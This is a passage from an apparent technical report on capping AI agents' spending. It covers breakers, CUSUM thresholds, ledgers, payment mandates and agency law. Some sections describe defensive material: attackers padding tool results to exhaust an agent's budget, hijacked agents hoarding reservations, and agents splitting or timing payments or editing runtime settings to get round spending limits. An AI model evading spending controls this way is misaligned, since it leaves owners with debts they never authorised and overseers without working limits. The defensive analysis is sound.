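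Fortune (2026) describes an even weaker arrangement. An executive named Jenkins paid for AI use from a prepaid wallet, which would normally act as a hard cap. But the wallet charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, so an empty wallet did not stop the spending. Jenkins did not notice until he saw the total.

Automatic resets also help a patient attacker. In one of Mohammadi's tests, an attacker spread a campaign over three budget periods, and the fresh budget at the start of each period let 72 per cent of it through.

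Before a restart, someone should find and correct whatever tripped the breaker. If the accounting agent had restarted with the same corrupted record, it would probably have entered the same loop. The operator should then compare the ledger with the suppliers' records, because calls in flight at the halt may have finished since. Any payment whose outcome is uncertain must stay charged. The operator also needs to recalculate capacity, since the incident may have used up part of it. Someone also has to decide what to do with open orders and positions, because an agent that restarts with no memory of them might place the same orders again.

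The trial restart comes after these checks and needs its own spending cap. Even with a $50 cap on each, trials that start automatically every ten minutes could lose $7,200 a day. The trials should therefore count toward the overall limit, and the breaker should stay halted after a few failed trials.

The chip-repair agent in *Don't Regenerate, Debug* has a useful test of whether to continue. It may take up to 600 turns on a task, but the software releases only 480 at first. The software releases the other 120 only if the agent has produced a new best version or passed 90 per cent of the cases in a full test. The agent cannot get more turns just by reporting that it is close to a solution. The limits are in turns because the cost of a turn changes with the model, so a solvency governor would also need a limit in dollars.

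Sometimes the agents are working properly but have used up their budget. In Mohammadi's simulation, legitimate orders that came after the rush had to wait until the next period. When an outside authority could approve up to 50 more actions per period, 93 per cent of these later orders went ahead. The approvals also added $75,000 of exposure, which the system recorded separately as an approved exception. This makes the extra risk visible but does not fund it, so if the company could afford to lose at most $250,000, whoever approves the exceptions must first find another $75,000.

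## Fast stops against false stops

A false stop blocks or halts activity that was legitimate and affordable. To avoid false stops altogether, an owner would have to wait until it was certain that spending was out of control, and by then most of the money would be gone. How early to stop depends on how often false stops and late stops happen and how much each costs.

### The probability at which stopping pays

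Let *p* be the probability that a run is a runaway, given what the breaker has measured. Stopping a healthy run costs *C*, which includes the lost work, the restart and somebody's time. Stopping a runaway saves *L*, the further spending it would have caused. Stopping pays on average when *pL* is larger than (1 − *p*)*C*, which gives the rule:

stop if *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

An owner might have 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them runaways. The owner's breaker catches 99 per cent of runaways but also stops 1 per cent of healthy runs. A false stop costs $20, and stopping a runaway saves $5,000.

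| | Runs per day | Stopped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaways | 10 | 9.9 | $49,500 saved |
| Healthy runs | 9,990 | 99.9 | $1,998 lost |

About 91 per cent of the stops are false, because healthy runs outnumber runaways by 999 to 1. The stops are still justified, because a stopped run has a 9 per cent chance of being a runaway and the rule requires only 0.4 per cent. The breaker leaves the owner about $47,500 a day better off, though an operator who saw ten false stops for every genuine one in the log might be tempted to switch it off.

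The same breaker would lose money if a false stop cost more than about $495, for instance by interrupting a customer's order. It would also lose money if stopping a runaway saved less than about $200, or if fewer than one run in 25,000 were a runaway. The last condition is hard to check because Khan's catalogue gives no rate of overruns, so owners have to count their own.

*L* includes only the money a stop can still save. If the breaker trips after a runaway has spent $4,000 of its $5,000, *L* is $1,000, and the most a false stop may cost falls from $495 to $99.

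The rule also assumes that the owner can absorb an occasional loss as long as the average result is good. If one runaway could bankrupt the owner, *L* must include the cost of insolvency, which pushes the threshold towards zero. The ledger therefore rejects any charge that would exceed capacity, regardless of probabilities, and the stopping rule applies to breakers that operate within that limit.

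In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of mistake for five language models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs without a budget, then replayed them and asked the same model at each turn whether it could still finish within a budget. Stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

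| Model | Turns of successful runs wrongly called impossible | Tokens saved on failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.2% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.9% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 6.6% | 64.1% |

These error rates are per turn, so the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the run. At 2.2 per cent a turn, eleven independent checks would wrongly stop more than a fifth of successful runs. The measured loss was much smaller, probably because many runs were short and the wrong verdicts clustered in a few runs.

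The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70 per cent of the time after 60 per cent of the budget was spent. All five tended to underestimate how much more they would spend. A governor can reasonably stop an agent that reports its task is impossible, but it shouldn't let an agent continue because of an optimistic forecast.

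### Delay and the time between false alarms

In the example above, the breaker checked each run only once. A real breaker checks after every call or every minute, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If healthy spending followed a normal distribution, then with one check a minute, the alarm that AWS recommends at two standard deviations would go off about every 44 minutes, and the one at three about twice a day.

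*Who Drifted* (2026) found the same problem in monitors that watch for changes in language model performance. A rolling threshold test raised false alarms on 67 to 75 per cent of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3 per cent for a test designed for repeated checking.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations instead of judging each observation separately:

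*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ − *k*)

Here *z*ₙ is the latest spending figure, measured in standard deviations above normal, and *k* is half the size of the increase the owner wants to detect. The breaker trips when *S* exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent normally spends $10 a minute with a standard deviation of $2, and the owner sets *k* at 0.5 and the threshold at 5. A minute at $10 lowers *S* by 0.5, though never below zero, and a minute at $14 raises it by 1.5. Starting from zero, four minutes in a row at $14 raise *S* to 6 and trip the breaker. An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal, or $16 a minute, would not have gone off.

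Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. In 1971 Gary Lorden turned this into a precise problem, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts. Lorden fixed the average time between false alarms and looked for the procedure with the shortest average delay in the worst case. Page's method turned out to be close to the best possible when false alarms are rare. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the resulting approximation:

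delay ≈ ln(*T*) / *D*

*T* is the average number of checks between false alarms. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much runaway spending differs from healthy spending. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a runaway raises the average by *δ* standard deviations, *D* is *δ*²/2. For an increase of one standard deviation, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 checks to the delay, however rare they already are.

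A more accurate formula in a set of course notes, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives these average delays, in checks:

| Checks between false alarms | Increase of 0.5 standard deviations | Increase of 1 | Increase of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.8 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 31.1 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 49.1 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

At one check a minute, an owner can cut false alarms from one every 1,000 checks (about 17 hours) to one every 10,000 (about a week) by letting a moderate runaway continue four or five minutes longer. The longer delay is worth it at $10 a minute, but not at the accounting agent's $833 a minute.

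Fleets need much higher thresholds. If each of 1,000 agents has one false alarm a week, somebody has to deal with one every ten minutes. To cut that to one a week for the whole fleet, each agent must average 10 million checks between false alarms. The delay in detecting an increase of one standard deviation only rises from 15 checks to 29, because it grows with the logarithm of the interval between false alarms.

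### Where agents depart from the theory

The approximation assumes that observations are independent, that healthy spending always follows one known distribution, and that a runaway switches it to another. Bourazas shows that when neighbouring observations are moderately correlated (0.5), a threshold meant to give one false alarm in 200 checks gives one in 38.

Agents' costs are correlated because each call usually includes the results of earlier ones. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express the total input of *N* calls as:

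*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T* / 2

*P* is the length of the initial prompt and *T* is now the average length of a tool's result. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 500, the first call sends 1,000 tokens and the twentieth sends 10,500. A CUSUM designed for constant spending will trip even though nothing has gone wrong. To avoid this, Bourazas predicts each observation from the previous ones and applies the CUSUM to the prediction errors. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends looking for changes relative to what is expected from the history.

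However, an agent's token use is hard to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Experts' difficulty ratings helped only a little. About 7 per cent of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they rated at over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own usage were too low, and their correlation with actual usage was at most 0.39.

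A threshold that suits one model can also fail on another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a CUSUM monitor that learns from healthy runs and watches an agent's text, certainty and tool use. When Dubey calibrated it on a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, it raised alarms on 75 per cent of healthy runs and ranked failures no better than chance. After recalibration on the Llama model's own runs, it could again distinguish healthy runs from failures. In the example of 10,000 runs, a false-alarm rate of 75 per cent would cost about $150,000 a day, three times what catching every runaway could save. An owner who changes models therefore has to recalibrate the breaker before letting it halt anything.

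Many failures also end before a CUSUM can accumulate enough evidence to raise an alarm. Dubey tested the monitor on 771 failed runs from another project, of which 61 per cent ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor detected none of those, but it detected about half of the runs that lasted at least nine steps after the fault. A quick end usually limits spending, but a single large purchase can do all its damage in one step, and only a check before the purchase can stop it.

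Even where the theory applies, the delay it predicts is a lower bound. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculated that a monitor with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would need at least about 1.3 tokens to detect that a model had started to make something up. The best detector tested took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught.

### Work that a hard budget blocks

A ledger also produces false stops, because it refuses orders based on charges that are usually higher than the eventual loss. In Mohammadi's purchasing simulation, average losses under the shared budget were less than half the company's tolerance, so the company could have afforded many of the orders it turned down.

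With a budget equal to the tolerance, the ledger allowed all routine orders placed before the price alert and 14 per cent of the rush that followed. With a budget of half the tolerance, it still allowed 93 per cent of the routine orders. With a budget of twice the tolerance, it allowed more of the rush, but up to 33 per cent of runs overdrew. The risk of overdrawing began to rise once the budget passed 1.5 times the tolerance.

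These figures follow from a rough count of orders. The budget covers about 30 average orders, and the agents make about 24 routine ones in a day. If the alert comes at midday, 12 routine orders have gone through, and the remaining budget covers 18 more, or 14 per cent of the 125 orders in the rush. Half the budget covers 15 orders, which is usually enough for the morning.

The rush uses up the budget that remains for the period, leaving too little for the afternoon's orders. In Mohammadi's tests, separate workflow budgets and a limited number of outside approvals both recovered blocked work. The approvals added $75,000 of exposure, or 30 per cent of the tolerance, whereas the separate budgets kept the company within its original limit.

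The simulation probably overstates the blockage somewhat, because it never returned money to the budget after a refund or cancellation. A company that recorded refunds promptly would have regained some of its budget in the afternoon.

### Softer responses

Slowing agents down is the mildest response. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends throttling when many legitimate runs together approach a daily budget, and a hard cutoff when a single run loops. Throttling only delays a busy but healthy fleet, though a purchase that misses its deadline may be worth nothing.

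A buffer below the limit absorbs late bills and charges that were too low, but it also blocks some work every day, even when nothing goes wrong. Halving the budget in Mohammadi's simulation was in effect a 50 per cent buffer, and it blocked 7 per cent of the routine orders. That loss is worth accepting if the charges might be wrong by half. If the charges are reliable, the buffer adds very little protection, since the full budget did not overdraw either.

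A short window stops a burst from using up the day's money, and a long one catches an agent that stays just below the short limit. In the purchasing example, the owner could keep the $250,000 budget for the day and add a limit of $50,000 in charges for any 50 steps. Routine orders use only about $10,500 in that time. The added limit would cut the rush from 18 orders to about six, leaving about $100,000, roughly what the afternoon's 12 routine orders require. Mohammadi did not test this arrangement, but did test a longer-running ledger set at 1.5 times the tolerance across several periods. It either shut the fleet down or made no difference, so the long limit has to be set as carefully as the short one.

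Asking a person to approve anything above a threshold turns a stop into a pause. The breaker in the first example stops about 110 runs a day, which would take about nine hours to review at five minutes each. If the reviewer's time costs $1 a minute and a short pause does no other harm, a false alarm costs $5 instead of $20. But the reviewer sees ten healthy runs for every runaway and may start approving requests out of habit. Thresholds based on payment size produce fewer requests, but an agent can stay below them by splitting a payment, so total spending needs a cap as well.

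A system can also reduce the work lost to a false stop by letting the agent resume. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reserves a fixed share of each run's budget for recovery. After a halt, software outside the agent settles the outstanding calls, checks which actions took effect and lets the agent resume from the last verified step. With a cap of 100,000 tokens and a recovery share of 10 per cent, ordinary work can use 90,000 tokens and all recoveries together can use 10,000. Restarting or renaming the agent does not refill the pool, and the number of attempts is also limited. A runaway that resumes can therefore use only what remains of the original 100,000 tokens.

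### Exhausting a budget on purpose

An attacker can use a governor to block legitimate work by making the agent spend its budget on something useless. Members of DN42 ran up an operator's bill by wasting the agent's outbound traffic. If the operator had set a low cap, the same trick would have shut the agent down early.

Zhang and colleagues study a version in which the attacker controls the results of a tool the agent already uses. The attacker pads each result with extra text and invites the agent to request another page. Because the agent keeps earlier results in its prompt, the owner pays for the padding again with every later call. With the 1,000-token prompt from before, 20 calls use 115,000 input tokens in total if each result has 500 tokens, and 970,000 if each has 5,000. A budget limits what the owner pays, but the agent then runs out of money before it finishes the user's task.

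Zhang and colleagues calculated prices for 69 attack sessions, of which 51 cost more than $0.10 and the most expensive cost $3.40. No harmless session cost more than $0.025. A $0.10 breaker would have caught most of the attacks without any false stops, although longer legitimate tasks could easily cost more than that.

Their defence limits the size of the prompt, its growth, the number of repeated calls and total spending. In a live test, it blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. Twenty tasks are too few to rule out a false-stop rate as high as 14 per cent, which would mean nearly 1,400 false stops a day in the example of 10,000 runs. Blocking an attack also leaves the user's task unfinished, whereas compressing old results before they return to the prompt lets the agent continue. On 12 tasks that required earlier results, agents with compressed histories completed 10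 or 11, depending on the provider, while agents whose histories had been deleted completed 2.

An attacker may be able to block agents that share a ledger without spending anything. Mohammadi warns that hijacked agents could hoard reservations. An agent that reserved the entire $250,000 for orders it never placed would block the other 49. Letting reservations expire would fix this, but only for actions that provably never started. Limiting each agent to 5 per cent of the budget would force the attacker to hijack 20 agents instead of one. An owner can also set aside part of the budget for essential work, such as payroll, and let only the agents doing that work reserve it.

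Sensitive breakers can be abused in the same way. If three identical errors halt an agent, anyone who controls a tool it relies on can halt it by making that tool return three identical errors. The stopping rule is based on the assumption that false stops are accidents that happen at a stable rate, which fails when somebody profits from causing them. In that case, giving each workflow its own budget and breaker helps more than improving the threshold, because it limits how much work one attack can block.

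### Setting the limit

The spending limit for a whole fleet has to be based on what the owner can pay. Within that limit, the cap on a single run can be set by how much healthy runs need, and a generous cap can cost little. Suppose 99 per cent of healthy runs cost less than $4 and 99.9 per cent cost less than $12. In the example of 10,000 runs a day, raising the cap from $4 to $12 avoids about 90 false stops, which saves about $1,800 a day at $20 each. If the governor checks the cap before every call, each of the 10 runaways can spend at most $8 more, or $80 in total. But if one fault affected all 10,000 runs, they could spend $120,000 instead of $40,000, so the higher cap is safe only inside a fleet limit that the owner can afford.

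Chen and colleagues give a procedure for estimating what healthy work needs. They take benign runs that verifiably finished and record how many tokens each subtask needed, including the reservation for its next call. A chosen quantile of those needs becomes the baseline. They then measure how far tasks left out of the calculation exceeded the baseline and add a correction large enough to cover most of them, plus a margin. With 99 tasks and an allowance of 5 per cent, the correction is the 95th smallest excess. An unfinished task counts as an infinite excess, so the method cannot set a limit if five tasks are unfinished. The software also refuses to start a subtask unless the full amount is available, which avoids paying for work that will probably run out of money halfway.

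Such a limit is based on past runs and isn't guaranteed to work for new kinds of work. Still, stopping the most expensive runs probably loses fewer results than the number of stops suggests. When Bai and colleagues compared runs on the same problem, accuracy peaked at intermediate cost and then levelled off, and the expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes tying an agent's limits to how well it withstands adversarial tests. Auditors would score how well it obeys constraints, resists fabricated information and behaves under pressure. Its lowest score would set its tier, and each tier would have a budget ceiling. Scores would decay exponentially until the next audit, with random checks in between. For example, an agent with scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 would qualify for a tier that requires 0.50. If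 scores decayed by 1 per cent a day, its lowest would drop below 0.50 after about ten days, and the agent would lose that tier's budget unless it passed a new audit.

Using the lowest score is sensible, because an agent that ignores its instructions does not become safer by being good at spotting false claims. Expiry is useful too, because Dubey's calibration carried over badly to another model. But Baxi has not tested the system, and acknowledges that somebody would have to find suitable thresholds and pay for the audits. One of the proofs is also wrong. Baxi defines an economy's safety as the average robustness of its agents, weighted by exposure, and claims that it never falls as agents join. If an agent with a robustness of 0.6 joins one with 0.9 and the same exposure, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

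None of the three tests measures spending, which is the more basic problem for solvency. An agent could pass them all and still repeat a failed call 15,000 times, as the accounting agent did. An audit score might justify lowering a limit, but not raising one above what the owner can pay.

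## Where the limit is enforced and whether it binds anyone else

A limit can stop only the actions that pass through it. The accounting agent did all its spending through paid calls, so a cap at almost any point those calls passed through would have ended the loop. An agent that also rents machines, buys goods and signs contracts can take on obligations in several ways, and most controls cover only some of them. Where a limit is placed also affects whether the agent can change it.

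| Place | What it covers | What it misses | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Any purchase the agent considers | The true total, unless a tool supplies it | The agent can ignore or forget it |
| Runtime | Model and tool calls made through it | Calls by another route | Yes, if the agent can edit the runtime's code or settings |
| Gateway | Requests from everyone who uses it | Suppliers the agent reaches directly | Only with administrator access |
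| Model provider's account | All usage billed to that account | Every other supplier | Only with administrator access |
| Card or wallet | Payments from that card or wallet | Unbilled work and signed contracts | Only with control over its rules |
| Payment network | Payments on that network | Other networks and signed contracts | Only with a new approval from the user |

### Instructions, runtimes and gateways

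The simplest limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives examples of customer requests, such as buying a list of school supplies for less than $100 in total. The agent has to remember the limit, add up the prices correctly and disregard any later message that contradicts it. A governor has to enforce the limit even if the agent fails at any of these tasks.

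A runtime can check each call in ordinary code, as TokenOps and Pollard do. It records which task each call belongs to, so it can cap a single run. But it often shares a machine with the agent, and an agent that can run commands there may be able to edit the runtime's settings or call a supplier directly. To prevent this, the owner can keep the suppliers' keys on a separate machine, where only a gateway can use them.

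Anthropic offers such a gateway for companies whose developers use its coding agent. By default all requests share one credential, so the provider's bill does not show who spent what. The gateway therefore keeps a separate count for each developer. Before each request, it compares the developer's recorded spending with their cap. It adds the estimated cost only after the reply, so calls still running don't count toward the cap. A developer who has spent $99.90 of a $100 cap could start 50 calls at once, at $1 each, and end up at $149.90.

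The gateway applies a group cap to each developer separately rather than to the group's combined spending. If a company sets a monthly cap of $500 for the whole organisation, each developer can spend $500, so 200 developers can spend $100,000.

If the gateway's database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway lets the request through by default. An agent spending $833 a minute could run up about $25,000 during a half-hour outage. The owner can have the gateway block requests instead, which stops everyone's work during the outage but prevents unmetered spending. The right choice depends on whether the owner could pay for what the agent might spend during the longest outage they expect.

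### The model provider's account

A limit in the provider's account covers every program that uses the account, including programs the owner has forgotten about. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts from hard limits, which reject requests. To set a hard limit, the owner must enter a monthly figure and switch on enforcement. OpenAI warns that the limit takes time to spread through its systems and that spending can slightly exceed it, but gives no maximum for the excess.

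These settings have changed meaning before. In May 2024, Willison (2024) quoted OpenAI's promise to reject requests above a project's monthly cap, and welcomed it as ending the risk of "accidental bankruptcy" from a popular demo. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user later reported that the organisation's monthly budget had silently changed from a hard limit to a notification. Hard limits are available now, but an owner who depends on one should test it by setting it very low and checking that requests fail.

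Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. Anthropic assigns tiers by usage history and account standing. Moving from the second tier to the third raises a customer's cap 200-fold even if the customer has no more money than before, so the cap doesn't show how much the customer can pay. Customers can also set their own lower limit. When they reach it, requests fail until the next month unless someone raises or removes it.

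Customers can also set limits for workspaces, which divide an organisation's usage. A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, but the organisation's limit covers all of it. Workspace limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit, which still applies. The organisation's limit is therefore the one that caps total spending.

Anthropic posts warnings for its Slack agent, Claude Tag, at 75 and 90 per cent of the monthly limit. An agent spending $833 a minute would go from 75 per cent of a $1,000 limit to the full amount in 18 seconds.

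An administrator can change these limits through software as well as by hand. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a command that deletes an organisation's hard limit, and Anthropic's *Set Spend Limit* documents one that overwrites an existing limit. Owners should therefore keep administrator keys away from their agents. A limit in any of these places fails if the agent can reach the channel that approves changes to it. Researchers reported this in November 2026, according to Jungco's *AI Agents Bypassed Spending Limits* (2026).

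Each provider's limit also applies only to spending with that provider. An owner who sets a $2,000 limit at each of three providers has authorised $6,000 in total, and none of those limits covers machines or data the agent buys elsewhere.

### Wallets that pay for agents

A spending limit enforced by a wallet can cover purchases from many suppliers. Fireblocks provides an agent for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource when requesting it. The spending limits are in Fireblocks' policy rules, not in the agent's code. Fireblocks holds the keys and signs only payments that the rules allow, so the rules still apply if an attacker takes over the agent's machine. The owner can cap each payment, for example at one digital dollar, cap hourly or daily spending, restrict payments to approved recipients, and require human approval above a threshold. Fireblocks advises requiring two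 approvers for any change to these rules.

The balance of the agent's vault also limits its spending, but only until the next top-up. A vault that the owner refills to $200 every day can pay out $6,000 in 30 days. The executive's prepaid wallet had the same problem, except that it kept charging his card for top-ups on no fixed schedule.

A low balance also doesn't stop the agent from promising more than it can pay. The x402 agent signs an authorisation, and a service working for the merchant settles it afterwards. The agent could sign two authorisations for $150 each while the balance is still $200. One would fail to settle, which protects the vault, but a merchant who had already delivered would still have a claim for $150.

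### Limits that travel with a payment

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) attaches the limit to the payment. A user who wants an agent to shop alone signs an open mandate, a digital record of what the agent may do. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that purchase and presents both. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to check the purchase and the company that supplies the card details to check the payment. If a card network is involved, it checks the payment too. These checks must run in ordinary code, not in a language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

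AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a mandate can carry: a range for each amount, approved payees, dates, a frequency and a total budget. Under a budget of $1,000, two payments of $400 pass and a third fails. Like a signed token that states a budget, the signed mandate cannot enforce the total budget by itself, because somebody has to add up the earlier payments. Two companies that kept separate totals could each approve two $400 payments, for a total of $1,600. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again before the last attempt has failed, but an agent that is a potential attacker may break that rule.

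AP2's documentation is unclear about units, which could also cause overdraws. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example has a maximum of 100.50, and it gives no unit for the budget. A company that reads cents as dollars would enforce a limit 100 times too high.

Visa gives the agent a payment token that only that agent can use, then checks each purchase twice. It compares the agent's request for payment details with the user's instruction, and the merchant's charge with the agent's request. If a user sets a limit of $150 for shoes and the agent requests $140 for a pair, a $165 charge from the shop fails the second check. Visa describes the product as still in development.

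Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, which merchants and card issuers can consult in a dispute. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, software checks the amount, payee and merchant, while details such as brand, colour and size only provide context. An agent with a valid mandate could therefore buy the wrong shoes, but not for more than the authorised price.

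These comparisons can limit a series of purchases only if the companies involved share a running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* reports that EMVCo, the card networks' standards body, has proposed a shared service to track each mandate's status, including cumulative spending limits. This service would provide the running total, at least for card payments.

### How valid payments add up to too much

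An owner might intend to spend $300 a week on data and allow payments of up to $100 to approved sellers. The agent can follow those payment rules and still buy the same $90 file five times, for $450, or split a $600 order into six payments. If the owner adds a weekly cap of $300, the agent can still make $600 of valid payments by spending $300 just before the reset and $300 just after, as with Fordefi's daily limit.

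In *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to rules applied to each transaction separately. They write that an agent can get around such rules by repeating, splitting or timing its payments, and that several agents can divide the spending among themselves. Their claim that authorisation policies do not capture cumulative spending is too broad, since their own classification includes policies with cumulative limits. A cumulative limit does prevent evasion by repeating or splitting payments if every payment counts toward the same total, although an agent can still time payments around the reset date.

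*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) was written by executives of ChainIT, which sells the design it describes, and it reports no test results. In its example, a finance director named Jane lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When $5,000 of the monthly limit remains, two requests for $4,000 each arrive together.

| Check | First $4,000 request | Second $4,000 request |
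|---|---|---|
| Payment limit of $5,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Monthly total without reservations | $20,000 + $4,000 = $24,000, passes | $20,000 + $4,000 = $24,000, passes |
| Monthly total with reservations | $20,000 + $4,000 = $24,000, passes | $24,000 + $4,000 = $28,000, refused |

ChainIT's ledger uses reservations and so avoids the race that Khan reproduced, which here would let the agent spend $28,000 under a $25,000 limit.

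The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. It may prepare this payment but not make it, so Jane and a second person must approve the exact amount and recipient. Their approval doesn't change the agent's own limits. But if the agent has already spent $24,000 that month, the payment brings the company's monthly spending to $74,000. The owner therefore needs a ledger above the agent's that also counts payments that people approve.

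### Obligations that no payment reveals

Every control described so far acts on a request or a payment, but an agent can also create an obligation by accepting an offer in an email. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that a financial agent should be defined by whether it can create or discharge obligations, not by how autonomous or articulate it is. The person or institution behind the agent remains the legal principal, the party on whose behalf it acts.

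Suppose Jane's agent signs a one-year hosting contract at $3,000 a month, with no right to cancel. The company now owes $36,000 over the year, but each invoice is below the $5,000 payment limit. Eight such contracts would commit the company to $288,000, yet the invoices would total $24,000 a month, which is within the $25,000 monthly limit. If the governor blocked the later payments, the suppliers could still demand the money.

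A solvency governor would therefore have to reserve the full $36,000 before the agent signs, which means both contracts and payments must pass through it. The owner could, for example, let the agent negotiate but keep the signing key in a separate service that reserves the contract's full value before signing. This works for formal signatures, but in many legal systems an exchange of ordinary messages can also form a contract.

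### When a hidden limit does not bind the seller

Whether the company must honour such a contract depends partly on agency law, which governs people who act for others. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told it to. It has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. Apparent authority can bind the principal even if the agent broke a private instruction.

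If Jane's company has paid a supplier for 20 of the agent's orders without objection, the supplier may reasonably assume that the next order is authorised. A $5,000 limit in the company's ledger probably would not make that assumption unreasonable for a $6,000 order, because the supplier could not see the limit. For a $2 million order, the supplier would have good reason to check with the company first. The agent's claim to have authority is not enough, because the supplier's belief must rest on the company's conduct.

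It is uncertain how far these rules apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as legal agents. That would hardly help the owner, because a court could treat the program's order as the owner's own, and a buyer usually cannot escape a contract by pointing to an undisclosed budget.

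Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of problems to solve, including authority and what third parties know, and propose solving some of them through APIs. A supplier's ordering API could reject any order above the agent's limit, so no contract over the limit would be formed. This is a good solution for suppliers who sell through such an API, but it doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to a purchase by email.

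Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline did not want to offer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay the passenger a small sum in compensation and rejected its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority. The case shows that a company can be liable for what its software tells a customer, but leaves open whether a hidden spending limit would release the company from a contract.

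An employer can try to recover a loss from an employee who exceeded their authority, but a program has no money to recover. Its owner could turn to the company that supplied it, if their contract allows such a claim.

### Published mandates, prefunding, bonds and insurance

The most direct remedy is to tell suppliers about the limit. A supplier who has received a mandate for $5,000 can hardly claim to have believed that a $36,000 contract was authorised. AP2 and Verifiable Intent provide signed records that could help inform suppliers, and an IETF (2026) draft proposes a way for an agent to prove its spending authority to a website. Blackburn and colleagues consider the main gap in existing payment systems to be that a counterparty usually cannot verify an agent's current authority for a transaction.

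Publishing a limit weakens the agent's bargaining position, though, because a seller who learns that the agent may pay $5,000 has little reason to offer $4,000. AP2 reduces this problem by showing each party only the constraints it needs, so the merchant need not see the payment budget. But a merchant without notice of the budget may not be bound by it. This matters little for an immediate purchase, since the company supplying the card details can refuse the payment before the merchant delivers. For a contract with later payments, the owner has to choose between revealing the limit and risking that it does not bind the seller.

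Mandates can also go out of date. If the company's capacity to pay falls and Jane lowers the limit to $2,000, a supplier with the old mandate may still rely on its $5,000 limit. AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry time, and ChainIT's design requires a live status check for high-risk payments. Both measures depend on suppliers turning away agents whose mandates they cannot check, even though they lose sales by doing so.

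Prefunding limits how much money an agent can pay out, and the Federal Reserve's prefunded accounts use the same idea. It protects an owner well when sellers demand payment before they deliver. It protects the owner much less under the hosting contract, where a vault with $10,000 would cover three invoices and leave $27,000 outstanding. The supplier could claim that amount from the company's other assets.

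With a bond, a third party called a surety promises to pay the supplier up to a fixed sum if the owner does not. A bond makes suppliers more willing to deal with an unfamiliar agent, but it does not make the owner more solvent, because the surety normally recovers what it pays from the owner. A $20,000 bond would leave the company owing the same $27,000, most of it now to the surety. If the agent had signed eight such contracts, the suppliers would also have to share the bond, though each may have relied on the full amount.

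On blockchains, the owner can instead deposit a stake that they lose if the agent misbehaves. Zhang and colleagues note that stakes and reputations give signals about an agent but do not ensure that a combination of transactions is correct. A stake also ties up money that would otherwise count toward capacity.

Insurance can cover part of the loss. If a policy with a $5,000 deductible applied to the remaining $27,000, the insurer would pay $22,000. However, an insurer may exclude contracts that the agent signed within its apparent authority, or argue that the owner's controls were inadequate. Owners may also set looser limits once they are insured.

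The payout on a valid claim may still arrive too late. Zhang and colleagues describe insurance for agent payments as working through review and dispute resolution after the event, but the hosting company's invoices fall due every month. Under O'Neil's escrow rule, the $22,000 adds nothing to capacity until the insurer has accepted the claim, and it can't cover a bill that falls due before it arrives.

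## Exposure limits in trading, payment and settlement systems

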